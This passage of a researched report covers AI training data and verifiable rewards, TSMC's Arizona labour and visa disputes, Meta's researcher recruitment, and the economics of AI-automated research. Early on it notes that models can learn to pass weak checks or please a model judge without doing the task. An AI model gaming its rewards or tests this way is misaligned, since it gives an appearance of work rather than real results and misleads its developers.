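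In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it had given a model already trained on text problems without worked solutions, and rewarded only correct answers in the right format. The model's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%.

For each problem, the model wrote a group of answers. Training then made each answer more or less likely according to

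**advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation**

If 4 of 16 answers are correct and score 1, while the others score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing.

Developers therefore need problems that their current model solves only some of the time. As the model improves, old problems become useless and someone has to find or invent harder ones. The checks on its answers must also be reliable, because a model can learn to pass a weak test without doing the task.

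No program can mark a legal argument, a biography or a piece of advice in this way. Developers can use another model as the judge, but the model being trained may then learn to produce answers that score well without being good. A detailed marking scheme can partly solve this problem. For HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI released in 2025, 262 doctors wrote 48,562 criteria for marking replies in 5,000 conversations, and a model applied them. Such schemes make some medical answers checkable, but they take experts a great deal of time to write. Human text and human judgement are therefore likely to stay scarce for longer in these fields than in mathematics or programming.

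### Paying people to write

Paying people to write enough text to replace the web's would be extremely expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year and would cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

Small amounts of paid work can still make a large difference. In 2022 OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank its models' answers. After training on this material, a model with 1.3 billion parameters had learned to follow instructions, and the contractors preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and contained more knowledge.

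As models improved, developers needed better-qualified people to train them. Mercor, a company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to write and mark tasks, said in October 2025 that it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day. That is about $550 million a year, or less than 0.1% of what the five largest American spenders planned to invest in 2026. Mercor is one of several such companies, and payments by ten companies of its size would still total less than 1% of that investment.

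Epoch AI suggested in 2024 that if data became the bottleneck, developers would start spending more on data than on computing. In 2026 they were still spending more on computing, which suggests that data was not yet the bottleneck, at least in fields where they could buy suitable data. Spending is a weaker guide to whether text is scarce when the sites that hold it will not sell.

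## TSMC's Arizona factories and the shortage of skilled workers

Building a chip factory takes thousands of skilled people, and running it takes technicians and engineers. In July 2023 TSMC said it could not find enough workers to install the machines in its new factory in Phoenix, Arizona, and postponed production. The project became the standard example of a labour shortage holding back chipmaking, but permits, costs and weak demand for chips also contributed to the delay.

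### A schedule that moved both ways

In May 2020, TSMC announced a single $12 billion factory that would process 20,000 wafers a month and employ over 1,600 people (TSMC, 2020). By July 2026, the plan had grown to $265 billion and 12 factories, including packaging plants, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). TSMC changed the starting dates for the first two factories several times.

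| Date of announcement | First factory | Second factory |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 2024 | not yet planned |
| December 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
| July 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
| January 2024 | 2025 | 2027 or 2028 |
| January 2026 | already producing | second half of 2027 |
| October 2026 | already producing | third quarter of 2027 |

The first delay was short. Volume production of 4-nanometre chips began in late 2024, with yields comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona*. Manufacturing Dive gives late 2024 as the target before the delay, so by that measure the factory was hardly late. However, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) described the factory as still increasing production in July 2026, so the start of volume production did not mean full output.

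The second factory, which will make 3-nanometre chips, is ahead of the schedule TSMC set after January 2024, but it will still open at least half a year later than TSMC first promised.

### The dispute over Taiwanese workers

Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, blamed the 2023 delay on a shortage of people with the "specialized expertise required for equipment installation". Fierce Sensors' *TSMC's Arizona plant delayed into 2025 amid worker shortage* gives his remarks in full. TSMC planned to bring experienced technicians from Taiwan for a short time to train local workers.

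A union of about 4,000 pipefitters, plumbers, welders and ventilation technicians responded by petitioning politicians to block visas for more than 500 foreign workers. Aaron Butler, who led Arizona's council of building unions, wrote that its members had built Intel's factories in the state for 40 years and supplied every hour of labour TSMC requested. He concluded that TSMC wanted foreign workers it could pay less, according to Tom's Hardware's *AZ Union Fires Back at TSMC's 'Offensive' Claims of Unskilled U.S. Workers*. TSMC replied that the foreign workers would not affect the nearly 12,000 workers already on the site.

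Liu and Butler were partly talking about different work. A pipefitter with years of experience at Intel can build most of a chip factory but may never have connected the machines TSMC uses or followed its methods for connecting them. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, supported TSMC. According to EMSNow's *TSMC delays US chip fab opening, says US talent is insufficient*, he said that people in only a few places, mainly Taiwan and South Korea, had refined the skill of building these factories over decades.

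Some evidence from Taiwan supports Butler, however. In August 2023 FTV News reported on an Arizona job open to inexperienced Taiwanese workers who held a TSMC supplier's permit. It paid NT$150,000 (about $4,700) for working the entire month, or about $16 an hour if that meant thirty ten-hour days. Entry-level chip technicians in Arizona then earned $20 to $25 an hour, according to Estrella Mountain Community College's *Complete EMCC's Semiconductor Technician Program & Get Reimbursed*. The job does not fit the claim that only specialists were needed, though one job is not enough to establish how contractors staffed the whole project.

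TSMC and the unions reached an agreement in December 2023. According to Construction Dive, the unions would recruit enough skilled workers, TSMC would help design their training and share its safety records, and the two sides would meet every quarter. TSMC promised to focus on hiring locally but kept the right to use foreign specialists.

The argument resumed in January 2025, when the national federation of building unions cited reports that about half the workers at the plant came from Taiwan (NABTU's *North America's Building Trades Unions Call for Federal Action* (2025)). The federation seems to have confused TSMC's employees with the construction workers. The New York Times had reported in August 2024 that about half of TSMC's 2,200 employees in Arizona came from Taiwan. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said half of the construction workers came from Texas.

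### Labour, permits or weak demand

By 2025 Wei was citing more causes. According to Reuters' *TSMC's US plant unlikely to get latest chip tech before Taiwan* (2025), he said that every step needed a permit and that the factory had taken at least twice as long to build as one in Taiwan. Phoenix had no rules for some parts of an advanced chip factory, so TSMC paid experts $35 million to help the city write about 18,000 of them. That was about 0.05% of the $65 billion TSMC then planned to spend, so the delay was a bigger problem than the expense. Nikkei Asia's *Inside the US chip revolution unfolding in Arizona* reports that a manager at United Integrated Services, a Taiwanese company that builds chip factories, expected one electrical inspection to take a day, but it took three months.

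The engineering company Exyte estimates that building a chip factory takes 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes the difference to American permits and to American crews not working around the clock. Training more electricians would help with the second cause only if enough of them were willing to work nights.

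TSMC also had problems with suppliers. Chemicals cost five times as much as in Taiwan, so TSMC shipped sulphuric acid across the Pacific to Los Angeles and trucked it to Arizona. Several chemical companies paused their own American factories because of high costs and a lack of workers.

TSMC also had little reason to hurry in 2023. On the call in which Liu announced the delay, Wei said that customers were still using up their stocks of chips and that TSMC's revenue would fall by about 10% that year. When Liu postponed the second factory six months later, he cited government funding as well as labour. Wccftech's *TSMC sees a delay in 3nm fab in Arizona* quotes him saying that overseas factories depend on customers' demand. TSMC was negotiating for American subsidies at the time, so it had a reason to stress how hard the project was.

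Demand also explains much of the later acceleration. In January 2026 Wei said that TSMC had brought the second factory forward because American customers had urged it to, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). Experience also helped. United Integrated Services had set up its own warehouses, found more local suppliers and hired nearly all of its 380 Arizona employees locally. TSMC began work on the third factory within hours of receiving the permit, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Starts Building US Chip Factory Within Hours Of Receiving Permit*.

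It is less clear that construction itself has become faster. TSMC started building the first factory in April 2021 and reached the main phase of equipment installation about 27 months later. It broke ground on the third in April 2025 and, according to Chen, plans to move in machines in September 2027, 29 months later. New Electronics' *TSMC looks to compress Arizona fab construction into just two years* reports that TSMC is trying to shorten construction to two years.

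Labour in Arizona therefore looks more like a cost than a fixed limit. TSMC could pay to bring workers from Texas and Taiwan once it had enough reason. According to 张, the company told analysts in October 2026 that its overseas factories would reduce its gross margin by nearly two percentage points that year and by three to four points in the next few years. Two points of its third-quarter revenue is about $930 million, a large sum that a company with a gross margin of 66% can easily bear. Wei's complaint in December about the wafer shortage was also about chip machines, not labour.

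### What the jobs are and how long they take to learn

The factory's permanent jobs differ greatly in how much training they need. TSMC says that its technicians do not need a degree.

| Job | Work | Usual training |
|---|---|---|
| Process technician | monitors production and checks wafers | a few months, or up to two years as an apprentice |
| Equipment technician | maintains and repairs production machines | a few months, or up to two years as an apprentice |
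| Facilities technician | runs the gas, chemical, water and power systems | 12 to 18 months as an apprentice |
| Process engineer | adjusts production steps and traces defects | a degree, then a year or more in a working factory |
| Electrician or pipefitter | installs the wiring and pipes | four to five years as an apprentice |

The shortest route is Quick Start, a 40-hour course that Maricopa Community Colleges offer over ten days. It can show people what the work is like, but it is too short to teach them to repair a lithography machine. In a job advertisement, TSMC (2025) promises new technicians another two to four months of training.

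TSMC's apprenticeships go further but are small. The first group, in April 2024, had eight people, and TSMC expected at the time to add 130 by 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC expands apprenticeship program in Phoenix, Arizona*. These 138 apprentices would fill about 2% of the 6,000 jobs that TSMC expects at its first three factories. In 2026 TSMC added a free course for equipment technicians with Arizona State University and planned to hire more than 100 of them by the end of the year (In Business Phoenix's *TSMC Partners with ASU on Fast-Track Semiconductor Training Program*). Most training therefore has to happen on the job, alongside experienced workers.

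Skilled workers matter because small losses add up over the more than 1,000 manufacturing steps an advanced chip goes through. If each step ruined one wafer in 10,000, about 90% would survive 1,000 steps, but if each ruined one in 1,000, only 37% would. An experienced team has seen most of the possible faults and knows which machine to check first, and much of this knowledge is not in any manual.

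Wei has said a new process is so complicated that its first factory has to be close to the research staff, so Taiwan will always get it first (Tom's Hardware's *Bureaucracy and distance mean TSMC's U.S. fabs may always be behind Taiwan*). For an older process, TSMC can transfer experience by moving people, and it relocated hundreds of Taiwanese workers and their families to Phoenix. Rest of World interviewed more than 20 current and former employees in 2024 and found considerable friction between Taiwanese and American staff over how to work. The good yields suggest that the transfer succeeded anyway, but they don't show that the factory could manage without its Taiwanese staff. A TSMC manager said the site "cannot keep relying on Taiwan sending people here" (Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Arizona struggles to overcome vast differences*).

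Forecasts of a national shortage of chip workers are less convincing than this evidence about experience. Deloitte, a consultancy that advises chip companies, predicted a shortfall of 70,000 to 90,000 workers over a few years, according to Entrepreneur. In 2023, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a lobby group, and the consultancy Oxford Economics produced a better-documented estimate. They forecast 115,000 new jobs by 2030 and concluded that 67,000 might stay empty, based on how many people were likely to finish suitable courses at current rates. They assumed that higher pay would not attract more students or people from other industries.

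Starting pay suggests that beginners were not very scarce. A starting wage of $20 to $25 an hour is $41,600 to $52,000 a year, while the median American electrician earned $62,350 in 2024. Intel also cut about 700 jobs at its Arizona site in July 2025, which put experienced chip workers on the local market. TSMC may still have struggled to find people who knew its machines, but that would be a much narrower shortage than the forecasts describe.

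### Electricians and the competition with data centres

Electricians and pipefitters can work on data centres as well as chip factories. The main electricians' union, the IBEW, estimates that electrical work makes up 45% to 70% of the cost of building a data centre, so a shortage of electricians would affect data centres more than most construction projects.

The best-known estimate of the shortage comes from Associated Builders and Contractors (ABC), a trade association whose members would benefit from publicly funded training and easier immigration. In January 2026 it estimated that American construction needed 349,000 additional workers that year, down from 439,000 for 2025. ABC multiplies the expected growth in construction spending by the number of jobs that a billion dollars has supported in the past, then allows for unfilled vacancies and people leaving the industry. The estimate covers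 all construction, including housebuilding, so it is weak evidence about the supply of electricians in Phoenix.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 818,700 electricians' jobs in 2024 and expects about 74,000 more, or 9%, by 2034. It also expects 81,000 vacancies a year, mostly because people retire or change occupation. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in 2025 that the country probably had to recruit and train half a million new electricians within a decade. That is nearly seven times the bureau's forecast if he meant additional jobs, but fewer than the roughly 810,000 vacancies it expects over a decade if he included replacements.

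Vacancies do not show a general shortage of construction workers either. BLS surveys found roughly 190,000 unfilled construction jobs in August 2025, down from more than 400,000 in early 2024. Higher interest rates had reduced other kinds of building while data-centre construction boomed. Some workers from those other projects could move to data centres, but house carpenters, for example, cannot wire a high-voltage switch room.

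Wages are better evidence of a shortage in particular trades and places. In late 2025 Skillit, a recruitment platform for construction workers, found that people on data-centre projects earned an average of about $81,800 a year, 32% more than those on other projects. Part of the gap may come from longer hours and differences in skill, and Skillit profits when employers worry about hiring. Still, a premium that large suggests data-centre builders had to outbid other employers.

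Large projects also need many people in one place for a short time. TSMC's site had nearly 12,000 workers in the summer of 2023 and 5,000 to 6,000 construction workers on an average day in late 2025. *Trump to break ground on massive Arizona chip plant expansion* (Cirrone, 2026) puts the number back at between 12,000 and 15,000 by November 2026. These counts may use different definitions, but that alone can't explain such large swings. Each time work slows, electricians leave for other projects, and TSMC's contractors have to compete to get them back.

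Texas, which supplied half of TSMC's builders, now has huge projects of its own. OpenAI's data-centre site in Abilene, a city of about 130,000 people, had more than 6,000 workers in 2025. TSMC started the fifth phase of its Arizona expansion on 4 December 2026 (Corrado, Pardo and Spector, 2026, *President Trump speaks at TSMC groundbreaking ceremony in north Phoenix*). It is also considering sites in Texas, which would bring it closer to the state's builders but also to the data-centre companies that want to hire them.

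Higher pay can attract electricians from other projects within weeks, but training new ones takes far longer. An apprentice who started in 2026 will qualify in 2030 or 2031, about when a chip factory begun that year would reach full output. Before then, contractors can use apprentices under supervision, and can assemble more of the electrical equipment in workshops so that they need fewer people on site.

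### Visas for factory specialists

The United States has no visa designed for people who come to start up a foreign company's factory, so companies choose among several that fit imperfectly.

| Visa | Whom it covers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| B-1 | visitors who install or repair machines bought abroad, or train others | they may supervise construction but not do it |
| E-2 | staff with essential skills at a company from a treaty country that invests in the US | must have the same nationality as the company's owners |
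| L-1B | staff with specialised knowledge of their company | must have worked for it abroad for a year |
| H-2B | temporary workers, including builders | normally 66,000 a year, and only if Americans are unavailable |

The Arizona petition opposed EB-2 visas, which lead to permanent residence and would have been an odd choice for a short visit. But *TSMC complains it can't find enough skilled workers* (Gordon, 2023) reports that TSMC was seeking E-2 visas. NABTU argues that companies should never use E visas for construction workers and should instead apply for H-2B visas, which require the Labor Department to check first whether Americans could do the work.

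Installing a chipmaking machine is partly construction. Connecting it to power, water, gases and exhaust pipes is normal work for electricians and pipefitters. A union can therefore describe much of the job as building work that its members should do, even if the company calls all of it specialised installation.

The same uncertainty caused a much bigger conflict in Georgia. On 4 September 2025 immigration agents raided a battery factory that the South Korean companies Hyundai and LG Energy Solution were building near Savannah. They detained about 475 people, including 317 South Koreans, most of whom worked for LG or its contractors. Many had come on B-1 visas or under the visa waiver programme, which allows similar short business trips. American officials said the detainees were working illegally. The companies depended on them to install and test equipment that few Americans had used.

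A chartered plane took 316 of the South Koreans home a week later. Hyundai's chief executive, José Muñoz, said the raid would delay the factory by at least two to three months, and South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, warned that companies would hesitate to invest in the United States. By the end of the month, American officials had confirmed to South Korea that its citizens could use B-1 visas and the waiver to install, service and repair equipment for their companies' American factories. The confirmation mostly restated existing rules, but companies could show it to border officers. Congress had still not passed a long-standing proposal for 15,000 visas a year for skilled South Koreans.

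The raid did not stop Korean investment. Hyundai announced a further $2.7 billion for its Georgia car plant two weeks later, and in November South Korea agreed the terms of a $350 billion investment package. That package also secured lower American tariffs, so it is poor evidence that companies felt safe. The raid is more likely to make projects slower and more expensive, because companies have to check each worker's visa and keep some specialists at home. This matters for AI as well as cars, since SK Hynix is building a plant in Indiana to package high-bandwidth memory and Samsung has a new chip factory in Texas.

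### Staffing in Taiwan and South Korea

TSMC can build faster in Taiwan partly because its suppliers are close together and their crews have worked on one chip factory after another. It also builds in special industrial zones that usually require a single permit, according to a news report quoted in Hot Air's *It's Still Hard to Build Things in the US* (2025). In Arizona it has needed thousands of approvals.

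But Taiwan does not have many spare workers. FTV News described a severe labour shortage there in 2023, and C. M. Lai, who runs United Integrated Services in the United States, told Nikkei Asia that Taiwan was short of land, electricity and "even talent" for long-term growth. South Korea's chip industry association has forecast a shortage of 54,000 workers by 2031, though, like its American counterpart, it stands to gain from public money for training.

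South Korean pay is more persuasive evidence. In September 2025 SK Hynix agreed with its unions to put 10% of its annual operating profit into bonuses, with no upper limit. For the third quarter of 2026 alone, that would come to about 250 million won ($185,000) for each of its roughly 33,000 employees. Much of this reflects record memory prices, and the company pays part of it later, but American factories now have to compete with these bonuses to hire experienced SK Hynix engineers.

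TSMC faces a similar problem within the company. It plans 13 new advanced chip and packaging factories in Taiwan over the next few years, as well as five or six abroad. The experienced engineers it sends to Phoenix cannot help start factories in Taiwan.

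## The contest for AI researchers

AI developers also compete for researchers who can judge which changes to a model are worth testing and who have already worked on large training runs. This group is far smaller than the workforce that builds and runs chip factories. Few people have worked on large training runs because few companies can afford the computing power. In 2025 Meta offered some of these researchers $100 million or more, compared with the $17.1 million earned by the median chief executive of a large American company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). How much this shortage matters depends on whether more computing power or AI systems can replace researchers.

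### What Meta offered

Meta began recruiting after Llama 4, released in April 2025, flopped. In June it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a training-data company, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, as Kahn reports in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (2026). Meta also agreed to buy the venture capital firm of two other recruits, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. Both deals were largely ways of hiring people, though neither counts as salary.

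The offers to individual researchers are harder to verify. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta was offering OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million (Nolan, 2025, *Meta’s $100 million signing bonuses for OpenAI staff*). Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, reportedly told employees that $100 million was some recruits' total pay, not a signing bonus. Wired reported that at least ten OpenAI employees received very large offers, some with shares they could sell at once (as cited in The Decoder, 2025). A Meta spokesman called the reported figures exaggerated, according to Particle News.

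| Payment | Amount | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 49% of Scale AI | $14.3 billion | public deal |
| Friedman and Gross's firm | over $1 billion | press and analysts' reports |
| Ruoming Pang, formerly of Apple | $200 million over several years | Bloomberg report |
| Top offers to researchers | up to $300 million over four years | Wired's unnamed sources |
| A few exceptional offers | over $1 billion | analysts' reports |

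Fortune (2025) gives the figure for Pang. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026), from SemiAnalysis, reports the billion-dollar offers. The contracts are not public, so the top figures may include shares that a researcher would get only by staying for years or meeting targets.

### Who moved and how rivals replied

Four well-known OpenAI researchers, Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren, joined Meta in late June, according to Fortune (2025). Within two months Meta had hired more than a dozen former OpenAI employees, according to Fortune's count (2025). OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff it felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something", in a message quoted by Quartz.

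OpenAI reviewed its researchers' pay, and other developers used retention bonuses and noncompete agreements, which stop people from joining a rival for a set period. California, where most of the leading American laboratories are based, does not enforce noncompetes against employees, so laboratories there have to offer money, computing power and interesting work to keep people.

Money alone did not always keep recruits at Meta. Some left for OpenAI after a few weeks, according to The Decoder. It also cites a Financial Times report that Zhao threatened to return to OpenAI and signed the paperwork to do so, after which Meta made Zhao its chief AI scientist. Meta says Zhao had led the science from the start.

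Meta and other companies were still competing for researchers in 2026. In July Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins, left Google for Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by former OpenAI staff, lost four co-founders within a year. According to Fortune (2026), Google and Meta can offer shares that researchers can sell within months, while shares in a young company may never be worth anything.

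A researcher who moves from OpenAI to Meta does not increase the industry's supply of researchers. Recruitment can spread useful methods between companies, but it mostly redistributes scarce people among them. Training more researchers is slow because a doctorate takes about five years and a graduate then needs a place in one of the few laboratories that run large experiments.

### What the new laboratory produced

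Meta's new laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Kahn reports that it scored 89.5% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, while the leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored between 92% and 95%. Muse Spark beat all of them on a hard medical test. These were Meta's own results, and Meta had earlier published flattering scores for Llama 4 from versions it never released. Kan and colleagues report that Muse Spark trailed two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on most benchmarks, and that anyone could download those two models.

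Meta says its new methods matched the ability of Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing. If so, the new recruits were responsible for only part of the saving. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a year of general progress would cut it by a factor of nearly three. Meta's team would then have contributed the remaining factor of three or four, and part of that was catching up from a poor model.

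An update, Muse Spark 1.1, followed in July. It still trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI on one coding measure, according to Fortune (2026), though Meta was aiming for a low price. Kan and colleagues thought it was about as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released five months earlier. Meta's spending had made it competitive again within a year, but they did not expect it to catch up with Anthropic or OpenAI before the end of 2026, even if all went well.

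### When very high pay makes sense

A company can justify such pay if the researcher makes its computing go further. The break-even point is

**share of computing the researcher must save = annual pay ÷ annual spending on computing**

A package of $300 million over four years costs $75 million a year.

| Annual spending on computing | Saving that repays $75 million |
|---|---|
| $500 million | 15% |
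| $5 billion | 1.5% |
| $50 billion | 0.15% |

The same researcher is therefore worth much more to a company with more chips. This helps explain why pay rose so fast even though the number of good researchers had not suddenly fallen. One decision about a model's design can affect everything the company trains for a year. Avoiding a mistake may be worth as much as a discovery. The package would also pay for itself if the researcher cut the chance of wasting a $1 billion training run by 30 percentage points.

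This calculation is too generous because the company could have hired someone else. Suppose the star would save the company 2% of its computing budget and a researcher paid $2 million a year would save 1.5%. The extra 0.5% is worth $25 million on a budget of $5 billion, which does not cover the extra $73 million in pay, but $250 million on a budget of $50 billion. The company also has to identify the star in advance, which is difficult because most results come from teams, and keep that person long enough to benefit.

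Even a large group of these researchers would cost less than the machines they use. Fifty researchers paid $75 million a year each would cost $3.75 billion a year, while the five biggest American spenders planned to invest an average of almost $140 billion each in 2026.

### Where researchers train and work

MacroPolo, a former research group at the Paulson Institute, made the best-known count of leading AI researchers. It sampled researchers whose papers were accepted by NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, and used them to represent roughly the top fifth of researchers.

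| Share of leading researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% |
| First degree from the United States | 20% | 18% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% |

By 2022, China was therefore training far more of these researchers than the United States, and many more of them were staying or returning. America's lead was larger among the top 2%, of whom 57% worked in the United States and 12% in China. But conference papers are an increasingly poor guide to the leading companies, which keep much of their best work secret.

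Chinese researchers who had already settled in the United States mostly stayed. In late 2025 the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, traced 100 leading Chinese researchers who had been at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still were. Meta benefited from this. The New York Times reported that all 11 of the first recruits named in Mark Zuckerberg's memo about the company's new laboratory were immigrants, and that seven were born in China.

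Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 reported that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the latest year alone. Chinese laboratories also depend less on foreign training than they once did. Researchers at Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. The United States could lose its lead over time even if it keeps nearly all the researchers it has now.

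### The $100,000 visa fee

In September 2025 President Trump ordered a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, which let American employers hire skilled foreigners for a few years. These visas had previously cost $2,000 to $5,000. By December 2026 the fee was not in force because a court had blocked it.

A judge in Washington upheld President Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas in December 2025 (Mekelburg, 2025, *Trump’s $100,000 H-1B visa application fee upheld by judge*). In June 2026, Judge Leo Sorokin in Massachusetts voided the fee in a case brought by 20 states (CBS News, 2026, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*). He concluded that it was a tax the president had no authority to impose (The National Law Review). An appeals court refused to suspend his ruling in July (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*), and the immigration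 agency agreed to stop collecting the fee, according to AILA, an association of immigration lawyers.

In September, Trump extended the order imposing the $100,000 H-1B fee for another year, according to Reuters' *Trump extends push for US$100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security has also proposed a $103,265 fee through the ordinary rule-making process, which could avoid one of the legal objections. The law firm Fredrikson does not expect a final decision from the appeals court until 2027.

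The visa fee would hardly affect the people Meta was pursuing, since it equals about half a day's pay on a $75 million salary. It also exempted people already in the country on student visas, a common route for researchers who take American doctorates. It would do more harm to universities hiring young researchers from abroad, many of whom earn less than the fee in a year, and start-ups would find it expensive too. Some of those recruits might have become the experienced researchers that laboratories later compete for. Even while the fee is blocked, uncertainty may deter employers, because they cannot know what a visa will cost next year. Reuters links wider changes in visa screening to decisions by Alphabet and other companies to expand in India.

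### Can researchers make up for scarce computing?

A laboratory can hire more people to choose its experiments carefully when it is short of chips, or run more experiments and think less about each when it is short of people. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour and computing can replace each other. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing, a laboratory that wants to do the same research at the lowest cost will raise its ratio of computing to labour by σ%.

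Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for research effort:

**F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))**

K is research computing, L is research labour and γ is the weight on computing. Suppose computing and labour have equal weight, and computing stays fixed while labour grows.

| Elasticity, σ | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour |
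|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 |

When the elasticity of substitution is zero, the formula becomes the min-of-inputs rule for a binding constraint, and extra researchers add nothing. Between zero and one, they help a little but cannot raise research effort above a ceiling, which is 2 in the second row. Economists call such inputs complements. Above one, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of computing.

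This matters most if AI systems become good enough to do the research. Better algorithms would then let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would find still better algorithms. Whitfill and Wu ask when this loop would make progress explosive without any new chips. They assume that algorithm quality, A, improves at the rate

**dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ**

Here θ is a constant, φ describes how past progress affects the search for new ideas, and λ is lower when researchers working at the same time get in one another's way. If σ is above one, explosive progress requires φ + λ > 1, which they consider possible. If σ is below one, it requires φ > 1, but then even a fixed team of humans would produce explosive progress, which they find implausible.

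### Two answers from the same data

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of computing and staff between 2014 and 2024 as relative prices changed. Their first version, which counts raw computing, gives a σ of 2.58, so labour and computing are strong substitutes. The second, which counts how many experiments a laboratory could run at the size of its largest models, gives −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On this estimate, extra researchers would be nearly useless without the capacity to run more experiments.

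A simplified example shows how both can come from the same history. A laboratory keeps the same number of researchers while their pay doubles and the price of computing falls by 90%. Computing becomes 20 times cheaper relative to labour, and the laboratory uses 1,800 times as much of it. Since 20^2.5 is about 1,800, σ appears to be 2.5.

But suppose its largest models have also grown 1,800-fold. A full-size experiment now costs 180 times as much, or 90 times as much relative to a researcher's pay. The laboratory still runs the same number of these experiments per researcher, so it has not replaced them with cheaper labour, and σ appears to be zero.

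The second version has some merit, because a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, but its estimate rests on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance. Once the calculation controls for training computing, the only variation left is in headcount, and the headcounts include sales and office staff. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

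The first estimate is also uncertain. It comes from only 27 annual observations and falls to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing differently. They describe that result as similar, but a value below one means that labour and computing are complements.

Chinese developers' short lag behind the American leaders suggests that some substitution is possible. Distillation and rented chips may also explain the short lag, so it does not establish the value of σ. The scope for substitution depends heavily on how well small experiments predict large ones. If AI systems got steadily better at such predictions, a laboratory could learn more and more from the same chips.

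### How much of the research AI already does

Programming was the first part of the work to change. Anthropic told Fortune in January 2026 that AI wrote 70% to 90% of the company's code. AI's share of research work may be smaller, because the easiest code to automate may not have taken researchers much time. AI has also improved efficiency directly. Whitfill and Wu cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found a way to cut the training time of Google's language models by 1%. On $5 billion of annual training spending, a 1% saving would be worth $50 million a year.

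In April 2026 Anthropic reported that staff it surveyed estimated that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. It cautioned that progress would speed up by much less, partly because research also needs computing. The formula for F roughly illustrates the difference. With equal weights and fixed computing, four times the labour raises research effort 1.6-fold if σ is 0.5 and 2.3-fold if it is 2.58.

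People are also poor judges of their own productivity. In a 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since, so the 19% figure is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgement is still a reason to treat surveys with care.

The remaining human work can also become a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates the most research a laboratory could do with unlimited computing if AI can perform only a share α of the tasks:

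**maximum research = L ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))**

L is human labour. Here σ measures how well one research task can replace another, not how well labour can replace computing. The formula applies when σ is below one. The table compares the maximum with what the same people could do without AI.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Maximum if σ is close to 0 | Maximum if σ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
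| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

As AI takes over more of the work, people can concentrate on what is left, but their time still limits progress. Automating the last few tasks therefore matters far more than automating the first half. A real laboratory would achieve less than one with unlimited computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists computing for experiments, for running AI systems that do research and for training new models as further possible bottlenecks.

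### Experiments, checking and judgement

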